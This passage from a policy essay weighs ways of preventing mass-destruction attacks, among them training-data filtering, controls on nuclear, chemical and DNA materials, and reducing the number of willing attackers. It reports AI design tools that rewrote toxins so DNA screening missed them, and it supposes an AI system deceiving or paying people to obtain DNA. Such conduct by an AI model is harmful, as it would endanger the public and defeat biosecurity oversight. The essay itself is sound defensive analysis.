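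- Inference gain comes from spending more computing on each answer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from tools and software built around a model, or from adapting it to a narrow task. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software flaw.
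- Asset gain comes from special resources that the developer did not have, such as classified documents, unusual equipment or private data on pathogens.

Inference gain lets a filtered model reason more from what it knows, and a search tool gives it facts it never learned. Asset gain may be the largest, since Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. But only actors who hold such assets can benefit, and graded access is meant to keep their number small. Controls on data therefore make filtering last longer by denying attackers the material they would need to replace what was filtered out.

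### Who must comply

Filtering protects against some threats much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise scientific knowledge, which appears in relatively few documents, but not on general tendencies. Other researchers found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. Filtering would probably do little to prevent cyberattacks, because much of the skill they require is ordinary programming. It also offers no direct protection against an AI system that uses harmless knowledge to pursue harmful aims.

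For biological weapons, one developer that doesn't filter its training data can defeat a filtering rule. Suppose ten companies can train a model good enough to help an attacker, and nine of them filter out the hazardous knowledge. If the tenth publishes the weights of an unfiltered model, attackers will download that one. If it instead guards the weights well and monitors its customers, filtering by the other nine still helps, because their models would do less damage if stolen or released. The rule therefore matters most for developers who publish weights.

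As long as training takes a large cluster, governments could check that developers filter out hazardous data without monitoring every processor. They could require inspectors to examine the filter and test the finished model before release. These checks would stop working once small groups could afford to pretrain a dangerous model on public text, which is also when controlling model weights would stop working.

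Controls on laboratory data could last longer, because experiments will still be necessary when computing is cheaper. But a single laboratory can defeat them by posting its results online, much as Joliot's team defeated secrecy about fission by publishing. Bloomfield and colleagues say their plan will work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopt similar rules. The United States could start alone, because most of the data in the highest levels comes from American laboratories, according to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. There are far fewer of those laboratories than computers in the world, and regulators can find them without knowing what people run on their home computers.

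## Controlling the materials that weapons need

Guarding model weights, keeping secrets and filtering training data all keep knowledge from attackers, but one leak can undo any of them. Attackers also need materials, and without them they cannot build a weapon, even with perfect instructions from a library or an AI model on a laptop. If every means of mass destruction depended on materials that could be controlled, governments could let the knowledge spread and ignore what people run on their own machines.

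Whether it is true depends on there being a chokepoint, a scarce input that a weapon cannot do without and that few suppliers control. Four conditions make an input a good chokepoint:

1. The weapon needs it, and nothing else will do the same job.
2. It is scarce, so an attacker cannot gather it from nature or buy it in a shop.
3. Sellers, guards or inspectors can detect it, or at least recognise an order for it.
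4. Few suppliers make or hold it, and governments can bind all of them to the same rules.

Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery meets only the first condition. Among real weapons, only nuclear ones come close to meeting all four.

### Fissile material

Every nuclear explosive contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or one of a few rarer materials that also come only from the nuclear industry. Designing a weapon is a much smaller obstacle than getting these materials, as the work of young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment suggested in the 1960s. Uranium ore is common, but turning it into bomb material takes either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium. No terrorist group is known to have built either.

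The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the world's governments, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the accounts with their own measurements. The inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. For fresh material that could go almost directly into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a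 bomb, within about a month. It applies these safeguards at around 1,300 plants and other locations.

Accounting works less well at the largest plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely on seals and cameras. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, describe an AI model that two American national laboratories are developing to spot anomalies in data from such plants. They add that the IAEA thinks AI could speed up the review of its camera footage.

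The agency's safeguards cover only part of the danger, because most weapons material belongs to states that already have nuclear weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates that the world holds about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 tonnes of separated plutonium, or more than 100,000 significant quantities. International inspectors do not check the military part. Each country guards its own, and the guards sometimes fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium.

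The record of thefts is reassuring but incomplete. Since 1993 governments have reported more than 4,000 cases of lost, stolen or misused nuclear and other radioactive material to an IAEA database. Most involved material useless for a bomb. A little over a dozen involved highly enriched uranium and a few involved plutonium, usually in gram amounts. In one of the largest seizures, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994, about a tenth of a significant quantity. The database cannot include thefts that nobody noticed. Still, no group has shown that it has enough for a bomb in the more than 30 years since the Soviet collapse left large stocks poorly guarded.

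### Chemicals with ordinary uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon. It also sorts some chemicals into three schedules by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the plants that members declare. They also verified the destruction of members' declared weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes in all, which finished in 2023. About 40 governments in the Australia Group coordinate their export controls on ingredients and equipment.

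Chemical weapons controls have done a great deal against armies, but they are weaker against small groups. Many different chemicals can poison people, and none of them is necessary in the way that plutonium or enriched uranium is for a nuclear bomb. Their ingredients, known as precursors, are often widely used to make plastics, pesticides and medicines, so thousands of companies make or sell them. The declaration rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention are also better suited to detecting state programmes. A plant has to declare its production of a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes tens of tonnes a year, and a terrorist needs far less.

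The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo showed how little the scarcity of materials protects against chemical weapons. It had thousands of followers, great wealth and several trained scientists, and it bought chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. At the time Japan had no law against making sarin. Parliament passed one within weeks, and Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention later that year.

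Aum is especially useful as evidence because it also tried to make nuclear and biological weapons. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there, but never came close to building a bomb. It grew bacteria and released them in Japan several times without any known deaths. One strain was a harmless type that vets use in vaccines. The sect had enough money and scientists to make a chemical weapon but not a nuclear one, as the chokepoint test would predict. Its biological attacks failed more from lack of skill than because of any control on materials, so a better adviser might have changed the result.

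The sect's factory, which was meant to make sarin by the tonne, never worked as intended. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing a million people would take an enormous quantity and a way to spread it. Gaps in controls on chemicals are therefore more tolerable than gaps in controls on anything that spreads by itself.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by post. Researchers use this service for many purposes, including developing vaccines and medicines. An attacker could use it to obtain genetic material for a pathogen that they cannot get from a laboratory or from nature. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers regard synthesis as the key chokepoint, because it turns a digital design into physical material.

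A DNA synthesis company screens an order by comparing it with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies started doing this voluntarily in the late 2000s. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has a common procedure for its members, but Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article from inside the industry, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Checks cost money and delay orders, so a company that skips them may win business from one that does not.

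*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers of synthetic nucleic acids have screening that outsiders can identify. This figure probably understates how much of the market screens, because Mehta and Hopkins say that the major providers commonly screened by 2024, and some companies may screen without announcing it. However, an attacker can choose the least careful company, so the weakest company's screening matters more than the average.

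Companies that screen their orders may still miss dangerous ones. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a past pandemic virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. This result is more worrying than the coverage figure because the consortium's members had promised to screen orders.

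*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers and 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Another target is for attackers to be unsure which companies might let an order through. This matters because a buyer who knew which companies never screened would succeed every time. If 80% of companies screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a company at random would fail 72% of the time and might be reported to the police.

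### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the first American DNA screening policy with independent verification and penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

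| Place | Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

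The American policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding from Congress. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would fill the main gap. Its central provision would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA providers in general to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Major American DNA companies support legislation for the whole market, which would stop rivals from undercutting them.

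The European proposal is broader and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. British ministers are considering amending existing law to require screening, though British rules could do little without similar ones elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. China has no national screening rule, although large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the consortium.

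One country's rules can affect companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think American rules for the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign companies would have to screen orders to sell to those buyers. International law also gives governments a basis for going further, though the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Pan and Cheng point out that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have effective laws that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists.

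### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers could weaken the fourth condition, because they let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company. To control them by supervision alone, a government would have to watch every laboratory that owned one.

The American policy instead builds the check into the machine. A new synthesizer may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. This check resembles the meters researchers have proposed for AI chips, but it should be much easier to implement because synthesizers are far rarer than computers and do only one kind of work.

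New US rules on synthetic DNA are weakest on machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the rules apply only to new machines, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but does not require it. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that companies will extend the checks to all their customers, but still welcomes the policy because it makes misuse harder.

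### Proteins that the software did not recognise

Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, began asking whether AI tools for protein design could rewrite a dangerous protein's sequence so thoroughly that the software would no longer detect it.

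*The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available design tools against the screening methods of four DNA companies. The team worked entirely in simulation and made none of the proteins. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes* puts the study's scale at more than 76,000 sequences derived from 72 dangerous proteins.

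Before the fix, DNA screening might have missed most of the redesigned toxins, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of the variants of one toxin escaped detection. The Microsoft-led team told the industry in confidence, spent ten months on a patch, and distributed it to DNA companies around the world before publishing. Particle.news reports that about 3% of the potentially working variants still escape detection after the fix.

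The 97% is an average across four screening programs and does not cover companies that do not screen. On the other hand, nobody knows whether the missed variants would work, because proteins with similar predicted shapes can have different effects. Toxins also do not spread from person to person. The study is therefore stronger evidence that screening can fall behind AI and then catch up than that anyone could have caused a catastrophe.

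Two later results favour the defenders for now. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the patched software a harder version of the test. Two of the four tools performed well without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that present design tools may be unable to make a protein that both works and escapes the patched software. But they warn that the existing software would become ineffective if design tools could make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Its replacement would have to predict what a sequence does, and no such system is ready for use.

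### Whether AI could find another route

Material controls would be weaker if AI found a substitute for the material or helped people make it. This is fairly unlikely for nuclear weapons. Advice can't change which materials sustain an explosive chain reaction. AI could help someone design an enrichment plant, but they would still have to buy specialised equipment, run it for a long time and hide it.

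Enriching uranium appears to be hard even with expert help. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, which had oil money and its own territory, but Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Robots that could build precision machinery might eventually make enrichment easier for a small group, but the group would still need uranium, a site and years without discovery.

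AI does more to weaken controls on chemicals. In 2022 scientists at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours after they told it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Some were known nerve agents and others were new. The scientists made none of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention would ban a new agent as a weapon even if its schedules did not list it, but a supplier or customs officer working from a list would not recognise it. Models that suggest alternative ingredients would cause the same problem. Chemical controls already let some materials through and each attack has limited reach, so AI adds to the existing danger but does not create a new kind of danger.

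Biological weapons are the most troubling case. Attackers do not strictly need synthetic DNA, because some pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory freezers. Few attackers have managed to use these sources, since most lack the skill, and the novices in the biology trial mostly failed even with a stocked laboratory. Attackers may get some of the missing skill from better models, along with ways to do without the material that suppliers control. The controls are therefore imperfect for the weapon where the world can tolerate the fewest failures, since an infectious agent may need to succeed only once.

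Border checks would not make up for a supplier's failure. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Dangerous genetic material can look like any other laboratory sample.

DNA screening is still worth having because it means attackers need more skill and time and risk being discovered. It is a poor substitute for defences against an outbreak, and Gronvall considers it necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. How long it remains useful depends largely on whether old machines disappear and whether screening software keeps up with design tools. Controls on fissile material could last for decades without having to keep up with new tools in this way.

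### Threats with no material to guard

A cyberattack needs a computer, a connection and a target, none of which is scarce, and AISI's tests showed how cheaply an open model can attempt one. Owners can make the most important targets harder to reach by disconnecting them, but this does not limit the attacker's supplies.

Mass persuasion is similar, since the campaigns that Puri studied could run on cheap hardware. Attackers depend on a fairly small number of social media platforms for their audience, and the companies that run them can limit false accounts. But attackers use the same services as everyone else, and telling a paid propagandist from a sincere user is much harder than recognising an order for plutonium.

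An AI system that is itself the danger needs only its weights, electricity and computing power. Computing power is the only one of these a government might withhold, and it works as a chokepoint only while a dangerous model needs a large cluster. Once the model fits on ordinary hardware, the computing power it needs is no longer scarce.

Material controls have some value against AI acting alone. A system that wanted a biological weapon would have to get DNA from the same suppliers as a human attacker, and a company that checked its customers might refuse it. The system could try to get around this by paying or deceiving someone with a laboratory, or it could attack the controls themselves. Pan and Cheng warn that AI may help hackers compromise nuclear infrastructure and supply chains. DNA screening also depends on software, so controlling materials requires keeping computers secure.

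Controlling hard-to-get materials removes the need to monitor processors in the case of nuclear weapons. It only partly does so for biological weapons, because screening may miss a dangerous order, and it does not help against software threats.

### How many people the controls watch

Material controls are a form of surveillance. Suppliers check identities, keep records and report customers to the police, and inspectors put cameras in factories. But the controls cover transactions in only a few goods, which most people never buy.

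Controlling weapons materials means overseeing far fewer places than monitoring all computation would. The IAEA applies safeguards at around 1,300 locations, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare roughly 5,000 industrial sites, and there are more than 700 known DNA providers, for a total of about 7,000. In early 2024, Nvidia counted more than 100 million personal computers with its RTX graphics chips, which can run AI models. That is about 14,000 computers for every site or supplier, and adding other computers and phones would bring the number of processors into the billions.

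The comparison makes material controls look slightly better than they are, because each DNA provider must also check its many customers. But most of these customers are laboratories and companies that already deal with safety officers and licences. A DNA company also has to read an order to fill it, whereas monitoring a home computer would expose private activity that no seller needs to see.

Funding is a harder problem than privacy. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new duties, and Esvelt expects biosafety officers to have much more work. Pan and Cheng suggest taxing AI developers according to how much their models add to the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and spending the revenue on the extra monitoring. Developers could earn credits by building tools for inspectors and export officials. The tax would suit the problem well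 because companies that make attacks easier would help pay to prevent them, but it would be difficult to collect from a foreign developer that gives away its model's weights.

Monitoring would also expand if governments applied the same method to common goods. The European Union already limits sales to the public of some chemicals that people can turn into explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Such rules may be reasonable for a short list of products. But if AI kept finding dangerous uses for ordinary products, the list would grow until officials were examining everyday shopping. Bostrom's thought experiment about Szilard raises the same problem, because the ingredients in it are glass and batteries.

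## Reducing the number of people willing to cause mass destruction

Controls on materials are meant to stop people who already want to attack. Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to. If almost nobody were willing to cause mass destruction, AI's ability to help people do it would matter much less, and there would be less reason to monitor anyone's computer.

The number of attacks to expect over some period is the product of three numbers:

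expected attacks = willing actors × share of them who are able × attempts by each able actor

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction, which implies at least 8,000 people worldwide. If one in a thousand of them were able to attack, and each able person tried once a decade, the expected number of attempts would be eight per decade. If cheap AI raised the able share to one in ten, it would be 800. To keep expected attempts at eight, governments would have to cut the number of willing people by the same factor, from 8,000 to 80.

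The share of people able to cause mass destruction has been tiny, partly because those who most want to kill strangers tend to lack the skill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could supply that skill. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. He also mentions evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, so lack of skill was never a complete protection.

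### Who would want it

Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complains that researchers study dangerous technologies closely but lump together the people who might use them. Torres compares a world of peaceful people who all have access to terrible weapons with a world of psychopaths who have only one such weapon. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons.

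*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) considers who would press a button that killed everyone. Such a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's, which rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. Killing everyone would not have helped the Irish Republican Army win Northern Ireland, for example. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

Torres then considers who might press the button. The two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had also planted propane bombs that failed to explode but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters and demanded programmes telling people to stop having children. Torres thinks all three would probably have pressed it. This is a guess, since hating one's school is different from hating humanity. But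 Torres thinks people with private grievances are probably the largest group of potential destroyers, and they are hard to spot because they need no organisation or ideology.

Some religious sects have wanted the world to end and others have killed themselves, such as the 39 members of Heaven's Gate in 1997. Torres found no notable group that combined the two aims. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can devastate civilisation without wanting everybody dead. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a later chapter by Torres, lists extinction as one of four possible goals, alongside killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting an apocalyptic war. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, for example, expected to survive the apocalypse and, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, to emerge from it as a new Christ.

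Philosophical motives are rarer. Negative utilitarians believe morality is only about reducing suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to require a painless end to all life. Torres lists negative utilitarians as a possible future danger. Knutsson (2017) replies that ordinary utilitarianism similarly seems to allow killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. Very few people who hold either theory would act on such a conclusion. But in May 2025, a man who opposed bringing new people into existence bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others.

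The most important distinction for policy is between people who want destruction for its own sake and people who might accept a compromise. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs because he wanted industrial society to collapse, offered to stop killing if a newspaper printed his manifesto. The *Washington Post* printed it in 1995, and his brother recognised the ideas and told the FBI. Kaczynski was willing to bargain over his manifesto, but no government could have given him the collapse he wanted.

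### Why nobody knows the number

Few known groups have seriously tried to kill on an enormous scale. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda are the best-known examples, and Osama bin Laden called getting weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. In 1972 two college students in Chicago planned to kill most of humanity with bacteria and repopulate the world with a chosen few. Other attackers used biological agents for limited ends. In 1984 followers of an Indian guru poisoned salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election, making 751 people ill.

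This record probably misses most willing people, because someone without the means has no reason to reveal the wish. It also provides little information about rates. If an event has not happened in 80 years, a standard statistical rule puts its rate anywhere from zero to about 3/80 a year, or one every 27 years. The past rate is also a poor guide to the future if AI gives more people the means.

Bostrom suggests comparing people willing to cause mass destruction with malicious hackers, some of whom have crippled city services for ransom, out of ideology or apparently from curiosity. He adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. Mass shooters may be a closer comparison, because most of them expect to die or go to prison. The Violence Project, an American research group, counted 172 public mass shootings that killed at least four people in the United States between 1966 and 2019.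 About 450 million people lived in the country at some time in those years, so roughly one in 2.6 million committed such a shooting.

That estimate is surprisingly close to Bostrom's guess, but it could be too high or too low. Many mass shooters wanted to kill particular people and might have refused to kill a million strangers. Some people who would never fire a gun might kill a million strangers if they could do it from home. The United States also has unusually many guns and mass shootings.

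The number of people willing to cause mass destruction could also grow. Bostrom expects that if someone destroyed a city, the idea would spread and more people would consider doing the same. Torres predicts that climate change and species loss will produce more apocalyptic sects and violent environmentalists, because such movements tend to grow when people feel that ordinary remedies have failed. Governments might therefore have to work hard just to keep the number from rising.

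### Why halving the number helps so little

Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from very easy weapons by only 5% to 10%. Because it is unknown how deadly such a weapon would be, he thinks a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people is roughly as likely to let them kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

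From one million to eight billion is a factor of 8,000, or about 3.9 powers of ten. Deadlier weapons reduce the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. That range always covers a factor of two, or 0.30 powers of ten, so the chance that the number needed falls within it is 0.30 / 3.9, or about 8%.

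Bostrom counts the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, as devastation. To see what larger cuts would do, suppose each attacker succeeds once and no two attacks kill the same people.

| Successful attackers | Deaths each must cause | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.5 million | 95% |
| 400 | 3 million | 88% |
| 100 | 12 million | 72% |
| 10 | 120 million | 47% |
| 1 | 1.2 billion | 21% |

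A government would have to stop 790 of the 800 people to cut the risk by about half. If it stopped 799, the risk would still be about one in five, because some of the possible weapons need only one user. Dissuading the first few hundred would save many lives, since each of them would otherwise have killed at least a million people, but it would hardly change the chance that civilisation survives.

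The result depends on many people being able to attack. Suppose instead that only 100,000 people have the training and equipment to use a new weapon, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. If employers could screen out half of the willing people, the chance would fall by nearly half, to 4.9%.

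### Screening the few who are able

Bostrom therefore sees more promise in screening during the first years of a dangerous technology, when using it still takes expertise and a particular kind of laboratory. Screening is also much cheaper and less intrusive when it covers few people. A test that wrongly rejected 1% of 100,000 applicants would deny jobs to 1,000 innocent people, while the same test given to everyone on Earth would wrongly flag 80 million.

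The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, show both the need for screening and how it can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax for the US Army, had sent them, but he killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, but the officials who cleared him had not looked at the records closely enough.

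American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must now assess their staff, and federal agencies also vet those employees. Bostrom argues that other countries have looser rules, so a dangerous person can look for work there, and that the American rules focus on access to samples even though information and technology are becoming the greater concern. Cheap AI would make this second weakness much worse. If a model could guide an untrained person through the work, people could cause mass destruction without needing a laboratory job, and screening would protect against only some of those able to do it.

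### Preventing radicalisation and treating distress

When anyone might be able to attack, prevention has to reach the whole population, and mental health care is a natural place to start. Emily Corner and Paul Gill studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone and found that about a third had a history of mental illness, a far higher share than among terrorists in groups. In the Violence Project's records, about 70% of mass shooters were suicidal before or during the attack. If an attack that kills everyone requires someone willing to die, treating suicidal people would remove one of the conditions for it, and treatment would be worth providing even if no such attack were possible.

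Treatment can't identify future attackers, though. Most people with a mental illness never hurt anyone, and two-thirds of the lone terrorists in Corner and Gill's study had no known history of it. Threat assessors, who judge whether a person who has caused alarm is likely to attack, look for more specific signs, such as a fixation on a grievance or someone starting to see themselves as a warrior. They still depend on someone noticing the person's behavior and calling them.

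Measuring whether prevention programmes reduce the number of would-be mass killers is almost impossible. Suppose that one person in a million will attempt an attack and that a programme halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 47 million people in the programme and another 47 million outside it. Evaluations measure attitudes instead, but someone who expresses milder opinions in a survey may not have become less dangerous. A government could spend a great deal on prevention without learning whether it had worked on the few people who would attempt an attack.

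### Settling grievances

There is better evidence that governments can reduce ordinary terrorism by giving people a nonviolent way to pursue their goals. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND found that, of 268 terrorist groups that ended between 1968 and 2006, 43% ended by joining the political process, 40% because of police and intelligence work, and only 7% because of military force. In Northern Ireland, most of the violence stopped after the 1998 agreement gave both sides a share in government.

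But the groups most willing to negotiate are mostly those Torres thinks would never want to devastate civilisation. Jones and Libicki found that religious groups were much less likely to have ended than other groups, and settlements offer nothing to people who want the world to end. If mass destruction becomes cheap, a government that met the demands of one person with a credible threat would also encourage others to make threats. Addressing grievances before anyone threatens violence is safer, though nobody can know in advance which disputes will lead to it. In 2004, for example, a welder named Marvin Heemeyer wrecked buildings in a Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer after a long zoning dispute.

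### Moral enhancement

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu call for research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good. A person with a car, for example, can kill several people in seconds but can rarely save as many. They also argue that science increases the harm one person can do, while human moral instincts evolved for small groups and nearby dangers, and moral education has improved behaviour much more slowly than science has increased power. In a 2008 paper, they suggested that if such drugs or genetic changes proved safe, they should be compulsory, like schooling.

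The philosopher John Harris objects that people who could not choose to do wrong would lose a valuable freedom, and that good conduct takes reasoning as well as good feelings. The biology is also doubtful. Early experiments linked the hormone oxytocin to trust, but in some later ones it made people favour their own group over outsiders. Strengthening that preference could be harmful, since many terrorists already feel intense loyalty to a group and a strong sense of injustice on its behalf.

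Bostrom's arithmetic implies that making nearly everyone kinder through treatment would leave most of the risk in place unless the treatment also reached the last few people willing to cause mass destruction, who are the least likely to volunteer. Forcing treatment on them would mean treating everyone in every country, which would intrude on people far more than monitoring their computers. Bostrom allows that a small general increase in kindness could help indirectly by making it easier for societies to agree on other protections.

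Better motives would not prevent accidents either. Torres imagines 500 well-meaning people who each have a 1% chance per decade of destroying the world by mistake. The chance that at least one does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Torres suggests combining moral enhancement with cognitive enhancement, because studies have linked higher intelligence to fewer accidents. Persson and Savulescu worry that cognitive enhancement would also make malicious people more capable.

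### Whether surveillance creates the people it looks for

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a manuscript written for the journal *Global Policy* in 2024, Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats the residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, too much like a fixed list. Ćirković attributes a significant share of its membership to totalitarianism. He names the effect after a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

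If Ćirković is right, surveillance meant to stop people willing to cause mass destruction could increase their number. Stricter monitoring would make society more oppressive, which would radicalise more people and seem to justify still stricter monitoring. He recommends opposing totalitarian movements and helping people leave extremism. He hopes that many people radicalised by oppression would be easier to win back, because their anger began as a moral objection.

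There is little evidence for the effect. Ćirković relies mainly on the novel and on scholars who have described the obsession with death in totalitarian movements. Kaczynski, the Columbine killers and the members of Aum all grew up in democracies or joined their cause in one. Closed societies may have produced similar people whom outsiders never heard about, but Ćirković doesn't count the cases in either kind of society.

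If surveillance stopped half of all attackers but also doubled their number, it would achieve nothing. If it stopped 90%, the number would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, which seems much less likely. The argument that surveillance provokes people into becoming attackers is therefore stronger against a weak or partial system than against the near-perfect one Bostrom describes. It is also a reason to prefer alternatives that leave most people alone, since these are less likely to provoke anyone.

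Ćirković thinks that even a partial reduction in the number of willing attackers would gain time, because an attack probably requires some minimum number of people working together. Bostrom disagrees that attackers would need to work together. In his example of easy nuclear weapons, hundreds of people who have never met could each destroy a city. Which of them is right depends on how much help an attacker needs.

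### The accomplice who refuses

So far, large plots have needed helpers, and helpers have often exposed them. The two Chicago students failed because recruits told the authorities. Even among the 119 lone terrorists that Gill and his co-authors studied, about 64% had told family or friends that they intended to act.

The more helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse and report it. If each helper independently has a 20% chance of doing so, a plot that needs ten has about an 11% chance of staying secret. A plot that needs two has a 64% chance, and one that needs none can't be betrayed by a helper. Real helpers are less independent than this, because leaders choose loyal people and isolate them. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, kept its scientists working on weapons for years.

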